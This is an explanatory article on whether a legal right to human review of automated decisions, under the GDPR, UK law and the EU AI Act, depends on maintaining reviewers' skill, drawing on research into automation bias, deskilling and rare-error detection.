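# Does a right to human review depend on keeping enough skilled human reviewers?

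## What is a right to human review, and why might it depend on a pool of skilled people?

A right to human review is a legal entitlement to have a person who can change an automated decision re-examine it. Suppose a woman applies for a welfare benefit. An automated system compares the income she declared with her bank records, finds a mismatch and refuses the claim. She thinks the system has counted a loan from her sister as wages, so she asks for a person to review the decision. Data protection law in the European Union and the United Kingdom gives her some form of this right, and governments outside Europe have also endorsed the idea.

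A reviewer then has to open the file. In her case this is a benefits official, and in others it is a clinician or a judge. An official who has decided hundreds of claims by hand has probably seen a family loan in a bank statement before and knows which document would settle the matter. An official who has mostly watched a system refuse claims may see the same mismatch the system found and confirm the refusal. The woman gets a review either way, but the inexperienced official's review is only nominal, meaning that it formally takes place but has little chance of detecting and correcting a wrong decision.

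Automation may leave officials inexperienced, because it takes away the ordinary work through which people learn to judge cases. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, trace this worry to a 1983 paper by Bainbridge about operators who must handle abnormal conditions after a machine has taken over the normal ones. The same worry applies to a benefits office, though the work differs from that of a control room. If it is right, a legislature can leave the right to human review unchanged in law while the skilled reviewers who made it useful gradually disappear.

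### What governments have endorsed

The right goes by several names. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *From digital rights to international human rights* treats "a right to a human decision" and "a right not to be subject to automated decision-making" as the same thing, and notes that people still dispute whether such digital rights are becoming human rights. *The right to human decision*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among those that have endorsed the right, and says the endorsers have jurisdiction over most of the world's population. But many of these endorsements are in AI ethics guidelines, which a person whose claim is refused may not be able to enforce.

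The same paper distinguishes three proposals that share one name. The first would give people a right to contest a machine's decision and have a human review it. The second would give them a right to opt out beforehand and have a human decide instead. Under the third, the law would keep machines out of certain kinds of decision altogether.

These proposals make very different demands on people's skill. If a legislature bars machines from criminal sentencing, judges keep sentencing and stay in practice. The more people use an opt-out, the more practice it preserves. Under a right to contest, the machine decides every case first and people review only the disputes, so the right relies on skilled reviewers but gives them the least practice. The term "right to human review" refers to this last proposal, and the worry about lost skill applies most strongly to it.

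Huq (2020) observed in *A Right to a Human Decision* that no jurisdiction had defined the right precisely. According to the 2026 conference paper, "human" and "AI" decisions are also becoming harder to tell apart as people and machines decide jointly. People also disagree about whether anyone should have the right at all.

### What the reviewer has to be able to do

To help the benefit claimant, the reviewer needs the whole file, including anything the claimant adds to it, and enough time to read it. The reviewer also needs formal power to reverse the refusal. But none of this helps if the reviewer cannot tell that the refusal was wrong.

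Gan and Gan call this last ability verification capacity. They define it as the capability to detect a specified error in a particular task without the automated checker. Excluding the checker matters because the claimant is disputing the machine's output, and a reviewer who relies on that output to decide whether it was right provides no independent check. The natural measure is therefore unaided performance, meaning how well a person does the task without the machine's help. An official can appear excellent when using the system and still perform badly without it.

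Skill also affects whether reviewers use their power. An official can have the power to reverse a refusal but never use it, because he or she lacks confidence in his or her own judgement. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* in 2025. It rejects the common belief that human operators will always have real authority to override a system. Operators may fear the consequences of overruling a system that turns out to have been correct, and where the data are complex or specialised, they may feel too poorly qualified to challenge the result.

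The EDPS's paper also describes a welfare case similar to the one above, in which a system that checks benefit eligibility encounters income records that conflict with the declared income, or hardship that nobody documented. The EDPS says the system should alert a human operator and hand over the case where necessary. This is oversight, which the EDPS discusses mainly as something that happens while the system runs and before its output takes effect. Review happens afterwards, at the request of the person affected. Oversight and review have different legal sources, but the official who looks at the claim needs much the same ability for both.

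### What the law asks of the reviewer

The best-known legal source is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Organisations may make such decisions only if a contract requires it, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, Article 22(3) requires the organisation, at a minimum, to let the person have a human step in, give their own side of the case and challenge the outcome. Article 22(3) sets no requirements for the human's knowledge, training or recent experience of the work.

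That paragraph may not cover the benefit claimant. A welfare agency usually acts under a statute, and when a law authorises an automated decision, that law must provide its own safeguards. PANELFIT, a European project that published guidelines on data protection, holds that these should include at least human intervention.

The expectation that reviewers be competent comes from official guidelines on automated decisions, written by the Article 29 Working Party, a group of European data protection authorities later replaced by the European Data Protection Board. According to PANELFIT, under these guidelines the reviewer must have the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision, and should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the person concerned has added. "Capability to change the decision" is a thin description of the skill required, because anyone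 with the right login can change a decision, but it is harder to know when a decision should be changed.

The guidelines use similar words on the separate question of whether a decision counts as automated at all. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London's local councils, quotes the test, under which human involvement takes a decision outside the "solely automated" category only if it is more than "a token gesture" and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the outcome. An Austrian court has since treated the training of advisers in independent assessment as one factor in that question, along with routine human scrutiny of results and several other controls. So a lack of competence could in principle make an organisation's reviews poor and also mean that decisions it had regarded as human were automated in law.

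#### The pending changes to the GDPR

The European Commission proposed two laws with similar names on 19 November 2025. The Digital Omnibus on AI amends the EU's AI Act and is now law. The Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and much else, is still a proposal.

The Commission's version of Article 22 allowed organisations to make solely automated decisions under certain conditions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. A compromise text of 21 May 2026, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restored the individual's right not to be subject to such decisions. It kept the wording of the clause on human intervention, which includes no test of competence.

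That draft did carry over one change that bears on reviewers' practice. Under its explanatory recitals, when an organisation says it needs automation to enter into or perform a contract, the fact that a human could also take the decision would not stop the organisation from automating it. A bank with staff who could make loan decisions could therefore automate them with less legal risk, while the requirements for the person who reviews complaints would stay as loose as they are today.

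The proposal has advanced since May. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that member states' ambassadors agreed a negotiating mandate on 21 October 2026. By then, the proposal had drawn more than 1,000 amendments, and the European Parliament had neither adopted a position nor set a date for a vote. Talks between the Council and Parliament can begin only once Parliament has a position. Meanwhile, the existing rules stay fully in force, according to *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a summary by the law firm NautaDutilh.

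#### The United Kingdom

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since voted to loosen it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which received Royal Assent on 19 June 2025. According to Shoosmiths, the old conditions on solely automated decisions will apply only where the decision uses "special category" data, such as information about health, ethnic origin or religious belief. For other decisions, an organisation may rely on almost any ordinary legal ground for using personal data. A disability benefit, which depends on health records, would stay under the stricter rules, but a benefit that depends on income alone might not. The safeguards still apply to all solely automated decisions, so the claimant can still ask for a human, state her case and contest the result.

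A new Article 22A will define a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. According to Shoosmiths, one factor organisations must consider in applying that phrase is whether the decision rests on profiling. Ministers will be able to declare that particular activities fall inside or outside the definition. Shoosmiths summarise the law as expecting human review to be "timely, meaningful, and competent". These changes had not taken effect as of 1 January 2026, and the firm thought the outstanding changes would probably do so in early 2026.

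Shoosmiths point out that under the old rules, organisations had an incentive to involve people in making decisions, because that kept those decisions outside Article 22. The reform removes this incentive for decisions without sensitive data. The firm suggests that people will remain important for checking decisions afterwards but need no longer take part in making them. The law would then stop encouraging councils to have officials decide ordinary claims, but would still rely on officials' skill to correct bad decisions.

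#### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring skill explicitly. Gan and Gan summarise the two relevant provisions. Article 14 requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively and are aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to miss what it fails to flag, even when one could have known better. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use such systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Unlike the GDPR, the Act includes all three requirements in the law itself. However, this duty concerns oversight of the system, and the claimant's request for a new review of her own case still rests on data protection law.

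Gan and Gan object that the Act does not specify how people are to stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how anyone is to verify their competence for periods when the automated part is unavailable. An agency might appoint a benefits officer with twenty years' experience, clearly qualified at the time, to oversee its new system. Eight years later, the officer may have decided hardly any claims since the appointment, and the Act would give the agency no method for checking whether the officer was still competent. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power do have such a method, a practice floor, which is a rule that a person must do a minimum amount of the work by hand to stay qualified.

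The Digital Omnibus on AI has delayed this duty. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that it took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. These include systems that govern access to essential services, so in late 2026 the one provision that requires competence, training and authority together does not yet bind the benefits agency in the example.

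The amendment also softened a wider duty on training. Article 4 had obliged organisations to ensure that their staff were "AI literate", but now they must take measures that support the development of AI literacy. Recital 8 of the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that stringent obligations would not suit every kind of organisation and would burden smaller firms. According to NautaDutilh, the Commission had wanted to drop the binding duty altogether. For a reviewer, this loss is smaller than it sounds, because AI literacy is knowledge about AI systems and their use, and an official could have plenty of it without knowing how benefit rules treat a loan from a sister.

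### Why a pool, and what happens to it

Everyone subject to automated decisions may hold a right to human review, and they all draw on the same limited group of people. This reviewer pool consists of everyone who can competently review a given kind of decision at a given time, plus those in training. The pool includes trainees because reviewers retire, and a claimant who asks for review in ten years will depend on whoever is learning the work now.

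Reviewers learn mostly from routine cases, the largely uncontested decisions that make up most of a caseload. Organisations usually automate these cases first.

Automating first decisions can reduce either how much practice reviewers get or how many reviewers there are. In a hypothetical agency, 50 officers each decide 200 claims a year. The agency then brings in a system that makes every first decision, and 400 claimants a year ask for a human review. If all 50 officers share the reviews, each handles only 8 cases a year. If two officers do all the reviews, they still handle 200 cases each, but the agency has only two reviewers and nobody else is learning the work. Those two also see only disputed claims, so they lose the regular exposure to ordinary, correctly decided claims that helps them notice an unusual one.

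A pool of reviewers can lose skill in two ways. Officers who learned to do the job without the system may lose that ability through lack of practice, which is called skill decay or deskilling. Officers who join after the system arrives may never gain the ability, because the system now does the work that taught it. This is failure to acquire skill, sometimes called never-skilling. An agency could avoid the first problem and still have the second. If its older staff keep their skills until they leave, a head count or even a test of current reviewers would not reveal the problem for years.

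### The argument, step by step

Put as a chain of claims, the argument runs:

1. Review is worth having only if the reviewer can recognise a wrong decision.
2. That ability comes largely from routine practice.
3. AI removes the practice.
4. Nothing replaces it.
5. So the right remains in law while review becomes nominal.

The chain can easily seem plausible as a whole, which is a reason to examine each link separately. Each is an empirical claim that could be false, and different evidence bears on each.

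Human review might be valuable even if reviewers have little skill at spotting mistakes. Some errors need no expertise to correct. If a claim was refused because a loan was mistaken for wages, the claimant can send in the loan agreement, and any literate official can see the error. Review might also do good without changing many outcomes, if people value being heard, or if an agency takes more care over its system because it knows someone may ask questions. A fair test would give reviewers with very different levels of experience the same files, with known errors planted in them. If the novices corrected as many wrong refusals as the veterans, and left as many sound ones alone, skill would not be what makes review valuable.

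The link between routine practice and skill depends on how people learn. It would be weaker if officials trained on courses, simulations or a few dozen well-chosen files did as well unaided as officials with years of daily casework, or if experienced people judged about as well after a long absence as before. A correlation between caseload and skill would not be enough to show that practice builds skill, since organisations may give more cases to people who were already good at them.

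Work records can help show whether AI removes the practice. An agency might automate a third of its claims and still leave its officers plenty to do. Officers might also learn more if automation took the easy files and gave them more time for difficult ones, and they may learn from the machine as they work with it. Gan and Gan accept that some forms of assistance preserve or even improve learning, but add that no single measurement taken with the assistance switched on can show whether this is happening. Convincing evidence against this step would be that officers' unaided performance was no worse after automation than before.

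"Nothing replaces it" is the boldest claim, and one good counterexample would refute it as stated. Gan and Gan suggest simulations, independent diagnosis and designed exercises as possible substitutes for routine work. They insist on judging these by what people have learned, not by hours of coursework or compulsory human clicks. If an institution automated its routine cases, adopted such a programme and kept test results steady, it would show that loss of skill is avoidable, whether or not other institutions did the same. Because this step concerns what organisations choose to do, a new rule or budget could make it false next year, whereas no rule could change how people learn.

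Review can become nominal without any loss of skill. Gan and Gan distinguish a reviewer whose competence has deteriorated from a capable one who has lost track of the case at hand and from one who simply goes along with the machine. Review can also be nominal because an official has only four minutes per file or no real power to reverse anything. From outside, all these reviewers can look alike because they confirm refusal after refusal, but so can a competent reviewer checking a system that is nearly always right. More practice would help only the reviewer whose skill has deteriorated. Evidence for the argument therefore has to show that reviewers once caught errors unaided that they or their successors now miss, and that the loss of routine cases is the reason.

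## What separates real review from nominal review?

Suppose three officials each review the claim of the woman whose loan the system misclassified as wages, and all three confirm the refusal. The first reads the bank statement and suspects a loan, but decides that the system is probably right. The second could spot a family loan in seconds but has sixty reviews to finish that day, so reads only the system's summary and never learns that the money came from a sister. The third reads every page but doesn't realise that the payment could be anything other than wages.

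All three officials send the woman the same letter, but the agency would have to fix a different problem in each case. An official who can judge the case but defers to the machine shows automation bias. An official who has not followed the case lacks what researchers call situation awareness, a grasp of the facts that matter at that moment. An official who cannot judge the case has lost the skill or never had it.

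*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) discusses all three problems in people who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out many steps of a task on their own. Users who must approve one step after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop looking closely at what they approve. This can happen to an expert in the first week, long before their skills could fade.

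### Each failure needs a different cure

One remedy for officials who defer to the algorithm is to have them decide some cases before they see its answer, then compare the two. The consultation draft of *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), guidance from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), includes this technique, known as cognitive forcing. The European Data Protection Supervisor cites research in which people who encountered a system's failures during training later showed less automation bias.

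Reviewers also defer to algorithms out of fear. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories. Advisers had formal authority to change the category but rarely did. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, a handbook for advisers stated that the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned them against correcting profiles "because the Ministry will check it". The EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. More practice in assessing job seekers would not have helped an adviser who knew the category was wrong but was afraid to change it.

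An official who has lost track of the case needs time, the full file and permission to contact the claimant. In the Dutch draft's example, an algorithm flags a payment as possible fraud because someone misplaced a comma. A person will quickly see the typing error, but only if the job allows time to look at the entry.

None of this would help the official who cannot tell a loan from wages. With an extra hour, he or she would still confirm the refusal. If asked to decide before seeing the system's answer, he or she would probably still get it wrong. This official needs training and practice in deciding benefit claims.

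The three failures can also cause one another. For example, officials may defer to the automated system because they no longer trust their own knowledge of the benefit rules. An agency that notices only the deference may send them on a course about automation bias.

### Override rates and review times

A careful reviewer and a careless one can overrule the system equally often, even though this rate is the easiest thing for an agency to count. Suppose 400 claimants a year ask for review and 20 of the disputed refusals are wrong. A careful reviewer reverses 16 of the wrong refusals and, by mistake, 4 of the 380 sound ones, for an overrule rate of 5%. A careless reviewer who reverses every twentieth file without reading it has the same rate, but on average corrects only 1 wrong refusal and overturns 19 sound ones.

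An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS says this raises questions about how independently the officers judged cases. It does, but both reviewers in the example also agree with their system 95% of the time. An auditor would need to know which recommendations were wrong to tell which reviewer the officers resembled.

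A high override rate isn't reassuring either, even though it shows that reviewers don't defer to the algorithm. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reports that judges in several parts of the United States often overrule algorithms that recommend releasing defendants before trial. These overrides have often made outcomes worse. They have inflated detention rates, and in some places judges were harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

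Review time is just as ambiguous. A veteran who has seen the same problem hundreds of times may settle a file in two minutes, while a novice may spend an hour on it and get it wrong. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens declines to set an ideal review time because the time needed depends on the decision. Very short times can still rule out real review, since even a skilled reviewer can't read a forty-page file in ten seconds.

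Even an agency that knows its reviewers are missing errors has yet to learn why. It could find out by giving the same officials comparable files, each containing a wrong refusal, under different conditions:

| Why the official fails | Full file, ample time, system's answer hidden | Full file, ample time, system's answer visible | Usual workload, system's answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defers to the system | Catches the error | Misses it | Misses it |
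| Loses track of the case | Catches the error | Catches it | Misses it |
| Cannot judge the case | Misses the error | Misses it | Misses it |

Real officials will fit these patterns less neatly, and some will fail for two reasons at once. But ordinary monitoring covers only the right-hand column, where all three failures look the same. Only the left-hand column, which measures unaided performance, distinguishes missing skill from the other two.

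### What regulators count as meaningful

The Dutch authority published its final guidance on 23 July 2025, after consulting on a draft. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* summarises it under four headings. Reviewers must know enough about AI and consider all relevant factors, including ones the algorithm ignores. The technology must present information clearly and in context. The process must give reviewers manageable workloads and real authority to override the algorithm. The organisation must train reviewers and monitor how well the review works, partly by tracking override rates.

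The March draft went further on competence, saying that reviewers must have the knowledge and skills required to make the decision. One of its questions for organisations was "Would assessors be able to make the decision without the algorithm?", which is very close to asking about unaided performance. But it was one of dozens of questions in a document that the authority said was not a checklist.

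In the draft, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also noted that checking an algorithm's output can take different skills from making the decision, and can sometimes be harder. Practice on ordinary cases may therefore not be enough to prepare a reviewer. An official who has handled claims for twenty years might still not know, for instance, that the system tends to misread transfers between relatives. Where one person cannot master both the subject and the algorithm, the authority suggested a team in which people who know the subject work alongside people who know the algorithm.

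Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), uses a shorter test. Under its *Meaningful human involvement*, the test is whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect and has the "authority, discretion and competence to alter it". The ICO distinguishes this involvement from human intervention, which happens when someone asks for review after an automated decision. According to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?*, intervention has to include a review that can change the decision.

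Most of the regulators' detailed tests therefore concern people who take part in the original decision, while the benefit claimant wants someone to review it afterwards. The Dutch authority said the components in its draft were also relevant to later review, though it had not written the draft for that purpose. It seems reasonable to apply the components on authority, time and knowledge of the subject to later review. Monitoring works less well there, because someone who reviews a few disputed files a month makes too few decisions for an override rate to mean much.

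In its 2025 paper, the EDPS defines human oversight as meaningful if active human involvement improves the quality of the system's decisions. By that definition, a conscientious official with full authority and plenty of time does not provide meaningful oversight if they never improve a decision. An agency can apply this definition only if it has an independent way of knowing which decisions were good.

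The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) turns this into practical items for EU institutions, including a record of the competences each role requires, a maximum workload per shift, and periodic tests of how operators decide without the system's support. Those tests come closest to checking for lost skill. The checklist also recommends tracking override frequency, which on its own has the weakness described above. But the checklist is a voluntary self-assessment, which the EDPS says is not a formal test of legal compliance.

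Organisations struggle to meet even the looser tests. The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, and most believed that their software only supported human decisions, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. In a case study from the ICO's findings, a manager trained to review every candidate's score concentrates on the "green" candidates and only glances at the "red" ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated. The manager is equally skilled in both cases, so the difference between real and nominal review here is how much attention each candidate gets.

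Proving that review is real is also difficult. The Dutch tax administration, the Belastingdienst, listed the concerns of the country's privacy authority in its response to a letter from the regulator. One was that meaningful human intervention did not always follow when software selected a taxpayer for attention, or that the administration had not yet been able to show that it did. An organisation that keeps only override counts and processing times would have trouble answering that concern even if its reviewers were excellent.

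### Can people do what the policies ask?

Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, doubts that better definitions would solve the problem. He collected 41 policy documents from around the world that prescribe some form of human oversight for government algorithms. Of these, 23 were proposed or enacted laws, eight were policy guidance, and ten were documents about risk assessment tools in American criminal justice and child welfare.

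Twenty of the 41 policies restrict solely automated decisions, as the GDPR does, and twelve of these expressly let people ask for human intervention afterwards. Another fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion to depart from the algorithm. The remaining seven require "meaningful" human input but don't define the word precisely. They generally take it to mean that the people overseeing the algorithm can disagree with it, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information themselves.

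Green compared these demands with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask. They are poor at judging whether an algorithm's output is accurate, so they reject good advice and accept bad advice. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. Green argues that policies that rely on such oversight do harm because they make a faulty algorithm look safe and let agencies blame the official overseeing it.

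He is no more hopeful about the right to human review. People must know about the right and have the means to use it, and the decision may already have hurt them by the time they use it. He also expects the reviewer to have the same trouble judging the algorithm as anyone else.

That last step goes further than Green's evidence, much of which concerns people who see a prediction while deciding and have no particular reason to suspect it. A reviewer, by contrast, starts with a claimant who says the decision is wrong and may have documents to prove it. The questions also differ, since a bank statement and a loan agreement can show whether a payment was wages, while nobody can look up whether a defendant will commit a crime next year. For disputes like the benefit claim, Green's findings are a reason to test whether reviewers catch errors, but they don't show how many a well-supported reviewer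 would catch.

His own remedy also leaves a place for capable people. Before an agency adopts an algorithm for important decisions, he would require it to publish evidence that any human oversight it proposes works, and to win public approval. The agency would have to show that officials in the oversight role improve the decisions, so merely naming an official would not satisfy the law.

### Does expertise help when the machine is wrong?

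Skill alone does not fully protect people from a machine's mistakes. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they understood to be an AI system. The suggestions used BI-RADS, the standard categories for reporting breast images. According to the EDPS, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly when a suggestion was wrong, and readers at every level of experience were susceptible.

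The participants read medical images professionally, so loss of skill probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Experience made no group immune, but some groups may have been more susceptible than others, and a reader who resists half of the bad suggestions protects patients much better than one who resists a fifth. Correct suggestions can also raise accuracy, so the gap in accuracy between correct and incorrect suggestions may overstate how much the incorrect ones misled readers. Measuring the misleading effect requires readings made without suggestions.

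An earlier experiment, in 2021, came closer to providing such a baseline. 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short case histories, only some of which included a recommendation from a machine-learning system. Incorrect recommendations with a limited but easily understood explanation significantly lowered the clinicians' accuracy. The simple explanation seems to have made a bad recommendation more persuasive, although an agency might expect explanations to help its reviewers find mistakes.

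There is also evidence from child welfare that human reviewers can catch a tool's errors. Officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a tool that estimates how likely a child is to be removed from home within two years because of abuse or neglect. Staff see the estimate when they decide which reports to investigate, and supervisors have full discretion over those decisions. In 2020, De-Arteaga and colleagues studied cases where the tool had displayed erroneous scores. According to Green's summary, they found that staff were able to override many of the errors. Green presents this as an exception and cites it alongside another study from that year, in which algorithmic errors made experts' judgements worse.

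The Allegheny result is still important because it shows that people can catch a machine's errors during real work in an ordinary office. The staff still made the screening decisions themselves, using the algorithm's score as advice, so they kept the routine practice that full automation would remove. The result fits the view that practised people make useful reviewers but doesn't prove it, since a fair test would also need inexperienced staff facing the same wrong scores. The screeners may have succeeded partly because they knew things about a family that the score left out, whereas a radiologist and an AI system look at the same image.

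Newer work has mostly studied other obstacles to real review. In 2025, Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported experiments with 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending. Some received AI recommendations and others did not. The researchers used two AI systems, only one of which was designed to reduce bias. According to the EDPS, the professionals were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A loan officer may be able to see that a recommendation is unfair and still approve it because it suits the bank.

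Expertise can also be narrower than a job title suggests. Mitchell and colleagues report that expert users rely too much on AI especially when a task is slightly outside their field, as when an experienced programmer uses an AI agent to write in an unfamiliar language. In a benefits agency, a senior specialist in housing support might be in the same position when reviewing a disability claim. The specialist's seniority and years of experience may be why nobody worries about the review.

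### How much depends on skill

A rough calculation shows how these obstacles combine. Suppose an official working alone with the full file would recognise 90% of wrong refusals, but the workload leaves enough time to follow only half of the cases properly, and the official overrules the system in only half of the cases where it looks wrong. If these rates are independent, the official corrects 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 23%, of wrong refusals.

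Perfect skill would raise that to just 25%. Enough time to follow every case would raise it to 45%, and it would reach 90% if the official also stopped deferring. An agency in this position should deal with workload and deference before it pays for refresher courses.

Now suppose the official's skill has declined until he or she can recognise only 30% of wrong refusals. Even with unlimited time and complete independence from the system, the official would miss the other 70%. Skill limits how many errors review can correct, and the other conditions determine how close a reviewer gets to that limit. The real figure is probably worse, because an official who has lost skill is also likely to defer to the system more.

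The ceiling matters less for errors that claimants can prove, as the woman could with her loan agreement. It matters most when the claimant doesn't know what went wrong, or when the decision depends on a judgement that documents can't settle, such as how far an illness limits someone's ability to work. In those cases the claimant relies on what the official can recognise unprompted.

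## How is the skill of judging cases gained, and how does it fade?

An official who spots a family loan in a bank statement within seconds is usually recognising it from similar payments he or she has seen before, not working through the benefit rules. The psychologist Herbert Simon explained skilled intuition as this kind of recognition, in which a cue brings stored information to mind and that information supplies the answer. If he was right, much of a veteran's advantage over a novice comes from remembering many more cases. The value of human review then depends partly on how reviewers build up those memories and how long they keep them.

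### When experience turns into skill

Long experience doesn't always produce good judgement. Kahneman and Klein's 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, examined when it does. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying the errors of intuitive judgement, and Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options, but they agreed on two conditions. The work must offer valid cues, meaning signs reliably associated with what the person is judging, and the person must have enough practice and feedback to learn them.

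Nurses in neonatal intensive care seem to meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Stock traders fail the first condition. If public information could predict how a share will do, the price would already reflect it, so a trader can practise for decades without learning anything useful.

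People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein call settings where this happens "wicked environments", a term they take from the psychologist Robin Hogarth. They also repeat his example of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and his hunches kept coming true.

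Benefits work probably offers valid cues for some questions. Wages tend to arrive on regular dates, for instance, while a loan from a sister may be a single round sum. It is harder to tell from a file how far an illness will limit someone's work next year. Kahneman and Klein expect this unevenness within most professions and call it "fractionated expertise". Auditors, for example, may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud badly. Kahneman and Klein also cite an older review that listed accountants among the professions where experienced people performed well and court judges among those where they performed poorly.

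Officials may get too little feedback to become skilled at judging cases. An official who wrongly refuses a claim finds out only if the claimant disputes the refusal and someone tells the official the result. If most claimants give up instead, an official could decide claims by hand for twenty years and gain more confidence than skill. Kahneman and Klein warn that people's confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. Routine work therefore builds skill only where officials learn how their decisions turned out, and an agency that never told them may have less skill to lose than it thinks.

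### What a reviewer of disputes doesn't see

A reviewer who handles only disputes may get better feedback than that, because the claimant explains what went wrong and a tribunal may later rule on the case. But disputed claims are not representative of all claims.

Suppose 1,000 claims a year include an unexplained payment from a relative. In 900 of them the payment is a loan or a gift, and in 100 it is disguised wages. The system correctly refuses the 100 and wrongly refuses 20 of the 900. All 20 of the wrongly refused claimants ask for review, and so do 60 of the rightly refused. The reviewer sees these 80 files, and the payment was wages in 75% of them, compared with 10% of all 1,000 claims.

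75% is the right starting point for judging those 80 files, but the reviewer sees only 20 real loans or gifts a year, while the officers who used to decide these claims saw 900 between them. That leaves far fewer chances to learn the forms a family loan can take, such as instalments or a transfer through a cousin's account. The reviewer also can't tell whether 20 wrong refusals is a lot, because he or she never sees the 880 loans and gifts that the system classified correctly. The environment is also wicked in the same way as the typhoid doctor's, because if the reviewer confirms all 80 refusals and nobody appeals further, experience will seem to show that payments from relatives are always wages.

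Officials also learn from ordinary files where a rule stops applying. An official who grants many claims just under an income limit and refuses many just over it learns which deductions move a claim across the limit. Disputed cases are mostly refusals, because hardly anyone asks for a review of a claim that the system wrongly granted.

Kahneman and Klein didn't study benefits officials, so these lessons are an inference from their account of recognition. But they count the ability to notice that a situation is abnormal as a mark of real expertise, and that seems to require knowing what is normal.

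However, a course can apparently teach some of what people learn slowly through routine work. Researchers questioned the neonatal nurses about specific incidents and identified the cues they were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. The researchers then built a training programme that taught new nurses to look for the early signs. In this case, though, they needed experienced nurses to interview first.

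### Why people miss rare errors

Even a fully skilled person is more likely to miss something rare. In laboratory experiments, people searching a display for a target miss a larger share of targets when they are rarer. *The message matters*, a paper on computer-aided cancer detection, cites many such experiments, including several by Wolfe and colleagues.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether breast radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months they slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that only about 1% of the cases in that workload showed cancer. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 images in a single session, where half the cases showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in their ordinary work and 12%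 of the same cancers in the session. All six readers in the session found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in ordinary work.

The radiologists knew that the later session was a study, so the two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the gap, because the radiologists did worse when they thought they were dealing with real patients. The effect can be even larger for extremely rare targets. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

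The radiologists were just as expert in the clinic as in the session, so none of this is skill decay. Earlier research suggests that when targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and become less willing to call a doubtful case positive. More practice on ordinary cases might not help officials, and could even hurt, because each correct file they read makes the wrong ones a smaller share of what they see.

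If the effect carries over from images to paperwork, it also gives people who review disputes an advantage over people who monitor every decision, because a right to review lets claimants do some of the searching for errors. In the hypothetical agency that decides 10,000 claims a year, 400 claimants ask for review and 20 of their refusals are wrong, which is 5% of the reviewers' files. If those 20 were the only errors, just 0.2% of the decisions seen by an official monitoring all of them would be wrong. Still, a particular kind of mistake may be very rare even among disputes, and it will become rarer as the system improves.

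### What happens when the practice stops

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why automation tends to remove the practice people need to take over from it. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate a process because they regard its operators as unreliable, but they leave the operators whatever tasks they couldn't automate, including taking control when something goes wrong. By then the plant is already behaving abnormally, so the operator needs more skill than usual. But after months of watching a machine, a formerly experienced operator "may now be an inexperienced one".

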